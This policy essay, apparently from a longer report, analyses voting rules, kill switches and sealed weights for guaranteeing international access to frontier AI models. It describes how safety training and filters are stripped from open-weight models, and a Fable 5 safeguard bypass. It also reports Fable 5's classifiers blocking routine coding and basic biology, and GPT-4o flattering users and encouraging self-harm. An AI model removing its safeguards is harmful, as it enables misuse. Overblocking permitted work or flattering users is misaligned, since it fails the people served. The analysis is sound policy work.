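Under a unanimity rule, the default matters more than anything else. If supply stops unless the members vote to continue it, a single objector can end it, but if supply continues unless they vote to stop it, all ten must agree to end it. The default hardly matters under a bare majority.

In practice the default probably matters more than the table suggests, because some states will abstain. Suppose three of the ten states support the recipient, two support the supplier, and five are too afraid of the supplier to vote. Supply ends if seven votes are needed to continue it, but continues if seven are needed to stop it. A government that would never vote against its main AI supplier may still be willing to abstain. Delay also makes the default more important. If supply is suspended until the committee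 decides, three weeks of deliberation would cut the recipient off for longer than the June 2026 order did.

The effect of a voting rule also depends on whether supply needs approval or is the default. Unanimity, URENCO's rule, requires every voting member to agree. A weighted majority gives some members more votes than others, as Intelsat did for its heaviest users. A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts, such as two-thirds of the weighted votes and half of the states. The second count gives objectors another way to block supply when it needs approval, but makes supply harder to stop when it is the default. Under reverse consensus, a proposal passes unless every member present opposes it, so one supporter is enough.

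### The oil agency's default

Under the IEA's oil-sharing scheme, a finding by the agency's staff takes effect unless members vote against it. The February 2022 version of the founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, gives each of 30 countries three general votes, plus further votes based on its oil consumption. The votes total 190, of which the United States has 45, Japan 17 and Germany 10.

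Stopping general oil sharing takes 114 of the 190 votes, including at least 68 of the 90 general votes, so at least 23 countries must agree. Stopping help for a single country takes 81 general votes, or 27 countries, so a country that has lost its oil needs only three others to oppose the move. Consumption votes don't count in that case, so the United States has the same three votes as Luxembourg. If the treaty had required the same majorities to start sharing, eight countries could have blocked the general scheme and four could have blocked help for one member.

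The treaty has two gaps that an AI agreement should not copy. The default applies only after the staff make a finding. If they decline, a member can appeal to the Governing Board, but the board must approve sharing by an ordinary majority, which takes 114 of the 190 votes and half of the general votes cast. The United States, Japan, Germany and France have 81 votes between them, so they could block approval by not voting. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by letting a measured outage start the process without any official's judgement.

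The other gap is that an ordinary majority can now end the treaty. If all 30 countries voted, 15 with enough voting weight could end it, although stopping help for one member takes 27. Ending the treaty should be at least as hard as stopping supply under it.

Members seem never to have used compulsory sharing, so nobody knows how well the default would hold. The treaty is good evidence that governments, including Washington, will sign such a rule, but no evidence that they will obey it when obeying would hurt them.

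### How the WTO lost its appeal court

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has tested its default much more thoroughly. A panel, usually of three independent experts, rules on a trade dispute between members. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, members must adopt the panel's report within 60 days unless one side appeals or the members decide by consensus to reject it. Consensus means that no member present formally objects, so the winning state can prevent rejection by objecting. Under the older rules, adoption needed consensus, so the losing state could block it.

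Members set up panels and authorise retaliation by the same method. On 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on American tariffs and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States can block the request only once, because if it is on the agenda again at the next meeting, the panel goes ahead unless Brazil itself joins in refusing it.

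The losing state can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which should have seven judges, three of whom hear each case. Members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. Appointing a judge requires consensus, so one member can keep a seat empty, and the United States did so as the judges' terms ran out. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry, reports that only one judge remained in December 2019 and none a year later.

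A state that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a court that has no judges. The appeal is never decided, so the ruling never takes effect. METI counted 26 such appeals by the end of March 2025. The United States made another in February 2026, after a panel ruled against American tax credits that favoured domestic products. *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* records that members then took the ruling off their agenda. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes the ruling as sent into a legal void.

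Members opened 105 disputes between 2015 and 2019 and only 38 in the next five years, though the empty court may not be the only reason for the drop. At the November 2026 meeting, a proposal by 132 members to start filling the seats failed for the 102nd time.

The United States says the judges exceeded their powers by creating rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also objected that they missed their 90-day deadline. Under reverse consensus, a losing state could not vote down a ruling, so blocking appointments was the obvious way to resist. A supplier state that could not outvote a decision it thought dangerous would have the same reason to look for another way to stop supply.

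### Votes, keys and switches in MacAskill's draft

William MacAskill's draft for a joint AGI project includes votes, a split decryption key and shutdown switches. Who can stop supply differs for each. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and major decisions would need two-thirds.

| What the rule requires | Can the United States stop supply alone? | Can the others stop it without the United States? |
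|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes to approve supply | Yes, the others have only 48% | Yes, with just over a third of the votes |
| Two-thirds of votes to end supply | No, it is 14.7 points short | No, they have only 48% |
| A simple majority to end supply | Yes | No |
| Six of nine key holders to decrypt the model | No, it needs three other founders | Yes, any four founders can |

If ending supply required a two-thirds vote, the United States would need another 14.7 points. The other eight founders have 15 points between them, so if their shares were equal, it would need all eight, or some votes from later members.

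The draft treaty does not clearly prevent one state from blocking supply. Forethought lists "when to deploy a model" among the major decisions, but not when to withdraw one. If members treated withdrawal as an ordinary matter, 52 per cent of the votes would be enough, and the United States could cut off everyone else. Non-members face the same problem because they may buy access only while in good standing. Deciding whether a country qualifies takes two-thirds of the votes, but the draft doesn't specify the country's status when neither side has two-thirds. If a country loses access until members confirm its standing, the United States alone can keep it out.

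Selling shares could also undo the protection. Companies may buy part of the remaining 23 per cent of the equity but get no votes for it. If members counted only equity that carries votes, the American share of the vote would rise as companies bought in. Once companies held 22 per cent, it would be 52/78, or exactly two-thirds, which is enough for the United States to end supply without any partner. The treaty should therefore fix the American vote at 52 per cent whoever buys the shares.

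The split key can also conflict with the voting rules. If the United States and some later members approved a release with 67 per cent of the votes, any four of the other founders could still refuse to help decrypt the model. Those four would have only 7.5 per cent of the votes if the founders other than the United States had equal shares. If the United States voted down a release that everyone else wanted, six of the other eight founders could decrypt the model anyway, provided they had a copy of the encrypted weights. The extra condition in Forethought's summary, that two-thirds of the founders must also agree, would reduce the first conflict.

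Members could make the key match the vote by dividing it into 100 shares, giving the United States 52 and requiring 67 to use it. But that would bring back the American veto. To guarantee supply, it would be better to leave the key equally divided and oblige holders to use it unless members had voted to stop.

MacAskill included the shutdown switches to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once they have produced AGI, but the draft does not specify what one of the nine founders' leaders could do alone. If any leader could shut down every site, each founder would have a veto over supply. If each leader had a 2 per cent chance per year of using the switch wrongly, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent. If three leaders had to act together, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about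 0.06 per cent.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says in a footnote that the United States might not accept shared switches, and describes a milder version in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. If ownership followed the planned locations, the United States could destroy half the capacity, and each of the other founders about 6 per cent, assuming they had equal shares. No founder could then end supply entirely, but losing the American half would still leave many users without service.

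*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites proposals that would give every signatory a veto. Signatories would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding them. This makes sense for an agreement meant to restrain AI, but in an agreement meant to guarantee supply, it would let any one member block access for the others.

### Vetoes outside the vote

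A state can weaken an organisation by not paying its contributions. At the end of 2025, members owed the WTO 41.3 million Swiss francs, a fifth of its annual budget, and the United States owed 22 million of that (Lavanchy 2026, *Outstanding WTO Members Contributions to the WTO 2025 Budget*). The WTO prepared to cut spending by about 10 per cent (Reuters, *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears*, The Express Tribune). Late payers at first lose only the right to chair WTO bodies, according to Digital Journal, which also reports that the United States contributes about 11 per cent of the budget. In MacAskill's project, founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so the United States would supply 52/67, or about 78 per cent, of the founding capital. Withholding that share could stop nearly all of the project.

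IEA members adopt their budget by majority, which prevents one state from voting it down but doesn't make anyone pay. An AI treaty could require members to pay several years' running costs in advance, into a fund that the largest contributor doesn't control. It could also suspend the votes of members in arrears, as the UN Charter does in the General Assembly for states that owe two years' contributions. Suspension has stronger precedent than advance payment, and a supplier that expects to dominate the project will resist both.

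The WTO's rules contain a good remedy for blocked appointments, but it applies only to panels. If the two sides in a dispute can't agree on panel members within 20 days, either can ask the director-general to choose them. An AI treaty could give an outside official the same power to appoint its judges, monitors and managers.

A clause could also keep officials in post until someone replaces them. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had a weaker rule, which let judges finish their cases after their terms expired. In December 2019 one of the two departing judges declined to stay on, according to the Lowy Institute, which made the rule useless. The United States had also objected to judges serving beyond their terms. The clause should therefore be in the treaty itself, where every member has accepted it, and should name substitutes for officials who decline to stay.

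The most useful change would be to keep supply running during an appeal, so that an empty tribunal benefits the recipient instead of the supplier. In October 2026, WTO members discussed a related reform that would make panel reports final. Some members had already agreed to send appeals to arbitrators while the WTO's appeals court is empty. By March 2025 this arrangement had 27 participants, counting the EU as one. The United States, which made the arrangement necessary, was not among them, and because joining is voluntary, the arrangement does little to constrain it.

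A vote to continue supply doesn't give an American company an export licence. Before the treaty took effect, the supplier state would have to pass a law licensing deliveries and successor models for as long as the treaty lasted. The IEA treaty obliges members to pass any laws needed to implement it, and its rule on oil stored abroad requires the host government's agreement to "impose no impediment" to moving the oil in an emergency. These provisions are good models for the wording, but they are weaker evidence that a supplier would keep its promise, because a host rarely regards another country's oil as dangerous and a legislature can repeal its own law.

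**Withdrawal.** A state that has lost a vote may leave. IEA members must give 12 months' notice. Finke recommends only four months for a treaty limiting AI development, partly because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, and signatories may need to respond to an outsider that builds one. A recipient needs longer notice, so that it has time to replace what it will lose. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre is due to take 12 months, so the IEA's notice period is a sensible minimum. The supplier should have to deliver new models until the period ends, and copies already delivered should remain lawful afterwards, much as the duties in URENCO's American treaty outlast the treaty.

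The treaty could instead leave out any right to withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state then generally cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow it, the treaty's nature implies a right to leave, or all parties consent. Finke warns that a state with too little freedom to leave is more likely to break the agreement. States can also stop cooperating without leaving, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty. An AI treaty should require the same notice for a suspension as for a withdrawal.

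Whoever physically controls the machines can ignore any vote. The treaty can instruct operators to keep serving every member until they receive a certified decision to stop, and can spread machines and keys among states that would want supply to continue. URENCO is modest evidence that spreading the sites helps, since it moved Brazil's order from the Netherlands to Britain. None of these precedents shows an operator defying its own government because an international body told it to. If such a treaty had been in force in June 2026, Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed the Commerce Department's letter threatening criminal charges rather than the treaty's instruction to keep serving Frankfurt.

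## Keeping the power to stop misuse

Most protections against a cutoff also make it harder to stop a criminal or a reckless government from using the model. A treaty that preserved Frankfurt's access in June 2026 would have kept Fable 5 running even if the model's fault had been as dangerous as some officials thought.

### What happens when the messages stop

The conflict is clearest with sealed weights, which are encrypted models that run only in protected hardware on the recipient's premises. Their designers have to decide what the machines do when they receive no signal from outside. If the machines keep running, a recipient intent on misuse can disconnect them to block any stop order. If they shut down, the supplier can end lawful use by sending nothing. The machines receive nothing in either case, so no software can stop the misuse without also stopping the lawful use.

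An expiring permit only divides the risk between the two sides. A 30-day permit renewed daily would have outlasted the June cutoff, but it would also give someone who had taken over the machines up to a month to use them. A shorter permit would reduce the misuser's time, but it would also reduce the hospital's time after a cutoff by the same amount.

Stopping misuse also requires someone to notice it. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly so that it can study attempts to get round the safeguards. But under NVIDIA's scheme for sealed weights, the developer never sees users' questions. It might then be able to stop the model but have to rely on police reports, victims or intelligence agencies to learn when to do so.

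### How easily safeguards come off

A developer can put safeguards around a model or inside it. Filters are separate programs that inspect each request and answer, while safety training teaches the model to refuse. Users of a hosted model cannot directly access either, but customers can override the model's safeguards if the developer lets them retrain it. Anyone with readable weights can run the model without the filters, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes as trivial to disable.

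Trained refusals take only a little more work to remove. The usual method is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on a small set of new examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken it by accident. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Once a skilled team has posted such a version, unskilled users only have to download it.

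*Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written news summary, gives a second-hand account of a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A tester cut the model's refusals from 100 per cent to 5 per cent while keeping its core abilities. This took about ten hours and less than $500 of computing.

Some open models can be misused without being altered. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to write attack code. The model was well behind the best American models, which the testers ran with the outer safeguards switched off. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though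 the network had no active defenders.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences available. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines a leading experiment that supports filtering and concludes that it may add little or no resistance to tampering. A user can also supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. Nobody yet knows how well filtering can separate attack skills from the closely related skills that defenders need.

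A recipient that obtains readable weights from escrow can therefore turn off the safeguards, including the filters deposited with the model, and so can anyone who steals the weights.

### What changed in Fable 5

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 in June because it still ran every copy. The government's stated concern was a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and officials lifted the controls after Anthropic strengthened those safeguards.

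Fable 5 already relied on classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. According to Fortune (2026), at launch it blocked certain questions about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. During the cutoff, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

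The repair inconvenienced ordinary users. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It had made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the new classifier flagged still more routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop reports that security professionals had publicly complained that Fable 5 blocked much of their everyday defensive work. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that, after the model returned, users found it also refused basic biology questions. In August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent but kept its bar on areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

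Within two months, a restriction on two entire models narrowed to one on particular kinds of request, and part of that was later narrowed further. This is good evidence that a supplier can control misuse without cutting off a country. However, *Fable's Return and Fallout* also reports that Fable 5 launched with degraded answers about how to build powerful AI models. Whatever Anthropic's reason, a recipient trying to build its own fallback would need that help. An access guarantee should list the subjects the supplier may restrict, because otherwise the supplier could treat competition as a danger.

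### Who can stop what

The designs differ in how much a stop takes away and in who can order it.

| Design | What a stop affects | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Later versions only | The developer |
| Sealed weights on domestic hardware | The whole installation, from its next check | Whoever controls the key server or the chips' certificates |
| Joint authority to suspend | The whole installation | An agreed number of member states |
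| Suspension that lapses unless renewed | The whole installation, for a short period | A few members at first, more to renew |
| Removal of one capability or user | One kind of request, or one account | Whoever runs the filters and the register of users |
| Guarantee limited to less dangerous models | Only models outside the guarantee | The supplier |

Open release is the strongest guarantee of access to a model, for criminals as well as lawful users. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model but has no reliable way to disable existing copies.

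Sealed weights allow selective limits on use, because the developer signs the software that may run the model and can include filters in it. If a recipient removed a filter, the altered software would fail the chip's check and the recipient would lose the key. The installation could block requests for attack code while still serving a hospital, without anyone abroad reading the hospital's questions. This arrangement suits a recipient well, but it depends on protected hardware, and Gekker and colleagues still list developing that hardware among the field's main tasks.

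Filter updates would need their own rule. If the recipient had to accept every update, the supplier could cut off its access with a filter that blocks everything, but if the recipient could refuse any update, it could keep a filter with a known weakness. The two sides could agree on several thousand harmless test requests and let the recipient reject any update that blocked more than, say, 2 per cent of them.

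Removing a single user requires a reliable register of users. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality in June, so it responded to an order about foreigners by shutting off access for everybody. Two weeks later officials cleared the less guarded Mythos 5 for chosen American organisations while Fable 5 stayed off. They seem to have cared more about who had a model than about how strong its safeguards were. A recipient state could keep a register of its own ministries, hospitals and contractors, and suspend an account when someone produced evidence of misuse. This would work against a criminal in a hospital's IT department, but not if the government were misusing the model, because the government would control the register.

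### Nine members and a false alarm

Joint authority lets states act against a government as well as against a single user, but each member may misjudge an alarm. Assume that nine members vote independently on whether to stop supply. When the alarm is false, each wrongly votes to stop 10 per cent of the time. When the misuse is real, each recognises it 80 per cent of the time. If a stop takes *k* votes, its probability is

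*P* = Σ C(9, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *i*), adding the terms from *i* = *k* to 9

Here *p* is 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a real one, and C(9, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members from nine. If one vote is enough to cut off supply, it continues during a false alarm only when all nine members judge correctly, so the chance of a false cutoff is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61 per cent.

| Votes needed to stop supply | Chance that a false alarm causes a cutoff | Chance of stopping real misuse |
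|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 9 | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 of 9 | 0.8% | 99.7% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 91% |
| 9 of 9 | Almost zero | 13% |

Requiring four votes removes nearly all the false cutoffs and barely reduces safety. The choice between four and six votes is closer. With 20 false alarms and one real case a year, a four-vote rule would cause a false cutoff about once every six years. A six-vote rule would almost never cause one but would miss about one real case in twelve. On these figures, six votes are better only if a missed case does less than twice the harm of a false cutoff. Serious misuse could do far more harm than twice that of a false cutoff, so independent members should choose four.

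### When members stop judging for themselves

The members would not vote independently if the supplier state wanted a cutoff and pressed its allies to support it. In one such case, the alarm is false, the supplier votes to stop anyway, some allies follow it, and the others still err 10 per cent of the time.

| Allies that follow the supplier | False cutoffs if four votes are needed | False cutoffs if six votes are needed |
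|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.04% |
| One | 15% | 0.3% |
| Two | 47% | 2% |
| Three | 100% | 8% |
| Five | 100% | 100% |

A supplier with three obedient allies would control the switch under a four-vote rule, whereas a six-vote rule would usually prevent this. But dependence on the model can also keep members from voting to stop it. If three members never vote to stop it, a four-vote rule still stops 90 per cent of real misuse, while a six-vote rule stops only 26 per cent, because all six remaining members have to recognise the misuse. The right threshold therefore depends on which kind of pressure is likelier, and both are likely where one state supplies a model that every member relies on.

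Members can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same report. If 5 per cent of false alarms come with evidence that misleads everyone, at least that share will cause a cutoff, whatever the threshold. Some officials involved in the June order reportedly came to regard the document behind it as misleading. Several members should therefore have their own evaluators with access to the model. The US government could undermine this. In September it asked developers not to let Britain's institute test new models before release.

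### A stop that ends by itself

Automated misuse can spread while members decide how to vote. If members take 12 hours on average to decide, with times that vary randomly, and all nine recognise the danger, the first vote arrives after 1.3 hours on average, the fourth after 6.5 and the sixth after 12. If the number of computers under attack doubles every four hours, it roughly triples by the fourth vote and grows eightfold by the sixth.

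A suspension that expires automatically would let members act quickly without giving a few of them lasting control. For example, any two members could stop supply for 24 hours, after which it would resume unless six members had voted to extend the stop. This reverses the default in the earlier scheme of expiring permits for a split key, where access ends if members do nothing. The stop order would carry an end time, and the machines would have to be able to restart without a new key from the members that signed the order.

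Two members would wrongly trigger such a stop in 23 per cent of false alarms, so with 20 false alarms a year the recipient would lose four or five days of service. Letting each member sign only one short stop a year would limit abuse. Nine members could then order at most four between them, and a supplier with one loyal ally could order one. Under this rule the June order would have lapsed on Saturday evening unless four more members had supported it.

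The stop should also work in stages. The sponsors could first block one kind of request or one account, then send all requests to an older model, and shut down the installation only if neither step was enough. A hospital could keep using the older model throughout. Anthropic already reroutes individual blocked requests this way.

A hostile recipient government could still disconnect its machines from the network before the stop order arrived and keep running them until the permit expired. The members would have to make permits short enough to limit that time, and accept the risk that short permits pose to lawful supply.

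### Whether to keep a switch at all

Supporters of irrevocable access can cite the June order, because by Anthropic's account even Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit that had caused the alarm. A cutoff protects nobody if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. It may also drive lawful users towards models that no one can control. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, describes American licensing as almost completely ad hoc and thinks the damage to customers' trust is permanent. More companies are now considering open models, and the most capable of these are Chinese. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also supports sharing weights, calling safe open models public goods because they let many people inspect training choices and work on safety.

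The first argument for keeping control is that a wrongful release of weights cannot be undone, whereas a wrongful cutoff ended after 19 days. The comparison with other models also helped Fable 5 only because the reported technique revealed nothing unique to it. Anthropic regards Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model at the time, and than all but the most skilled people. Kahn, who is critical of how officials behaved, still expects trouble once open models can attack as well as Mythos 5, since anyone can remove their guardrails.

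The two sides differ mainly over how much harm a cutoff switch would prevent. Let *p* be the yearly chance of grave misuse, *M* the damage it would do, and *s* the share of that damage the switch would prevent. Let *q* be the yearly chance of a wrongful cutoff and *K* its cost. The switch is worth keeping if *psM* is greater than *qK*. If misuse has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would cost $100 billion, a switch that prevents half the damage has an expected benefit of $500 million a year. If a wrongful cutoff has a 20 per cent chance of happening and would cost $1 billion, the expected cost is $200 million a year, so the switch is worth keeping. But if attackers could do most of the damage with free models anyway, and *s* is only a tenth, the benefit falls to $100 million and the switch does more harm than good.

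Governments that agreed on every number might still disagree about the switch, because the recipient bears nearly all of *K*, while the damage from misuse may fall on other countries.

The best argument for tiered release is that *s* varies from model to model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green-zone model, because the risk would be acceptable even if somebody maliciously altered it. Yellow-zone models get a restricted or staged release, and red-zone models are not released for now. The limits are lower for open weights than for hosted models, because evaluators must judge what a well-resourced team could make the model do after changing it.

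An access guarantee could use the same zones. The recipient would receive readable weights for green models and sealed weights, subject to joint suspension, for yellow ones. The guarantee would not cover red models. This is better than one rule for every model, because the higher *s* is, the more sense it makes to keep control rather than grant irrevocable access.

Tiered release still has two weaknesses. The first is that somebody has to assign the zones, and a supplier could avoid its promise by declaring each new model yellow or red. Developers also have an interest in how the zones are assigned. The framework's co-author Z.AI publishes some of the most capable open models, and it cites its own GLM-5.3 as an example of careful staging. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access and published the weights after safety evaluations. GLM-5.3 is also the model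 that turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, so careful staging did not make it harmless.

The other weakness is that the guarantee may offer little that a recipient can't already download. If a supplier releases weights only after free models have caught up in every respect, the recipient gains almost nothing. The guarantee is valuable only if the supplier shares models that are ahead of free ones in ordinary work but not in dangerous skills. Moonshot tried to build such a model by removing cyber data. Researchers are also training models that keep dangerous abilities in separate modules, which a developer could withhold, though Tse and colleagues report that this has worked only at small scale.

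### Evidence and appeal

American lawmakers want kill switches for AI, but in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it is unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. A suspension clause in an access guarantee would have to specify all three. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but says they should do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the company shut the models down in June, it had received only verbal evidence.

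Members could base their technical test on the scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. The bypass in Amazon's report would have scored low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same and it worked only for a narrow task. It might have scored high on ease of use, because by Anthropic's account it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Simply adding up the scores could therefore overstate the danger of a harmless bypass. Members should require a high score for added ability before they consider the other scores. Someone other than the supplier should do the scoring, because a developer has reason to play down faults in its own product.

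In an emergency the two members that ordered the first stop could act before the evidence was complete. To extend it beyond 24 hours, they should have to provide:

1. A written account of the fault or misuse, naming the model version and the users involved.
2. A successful reproduction by an evaluator outside the supplier state, or logs that show the misuse itself.
3. A comparison with what free models can already do.
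4. A reason why blocking one kind of request or one user would not be enough.

Blocked requests alone should not count as proof of misuse. If a country sends a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, a filter that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest will block about 10,100 requests a day. Only about one in a hundred of the blocked requests will be dangerous.

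Logs are better evidence, but they record a ministry's questions, which may contain state secrets. The recipient could store the logs in encrypted form at home and open the relevant ones to a few vetted evaluators during a dispute. Details of the bypass also need protection, since publishing them before the flaw is fixed would help attackers. The recipient's own experts should still see those details, because otherwise its government would have to answer an accusation it couldn't examine.

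An appeal should go to a standing panel that already has members, technical staff and access to the model, because waiting months for arbitrators to be appointed would make the right to appeal worthless. The panel could have seven days to decide whether the evidence met the standard and whether a narrower measure would work. If it missed the deadline or had too few members to sit, service would resume. Otherwise, a supplier could prolong a suspension by blocking appointments to the panel, as the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body.

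The panel would sometimes be wrong, and resuming service by default would then put a dangerous model back into use. Members could reduce that risk by letting the supplier submit new evidence at any time and keeping the affected kind of request blocked until the panel ruled. Under those terms, the tax office would get its service back while the dispute about attack code was still unresolved.
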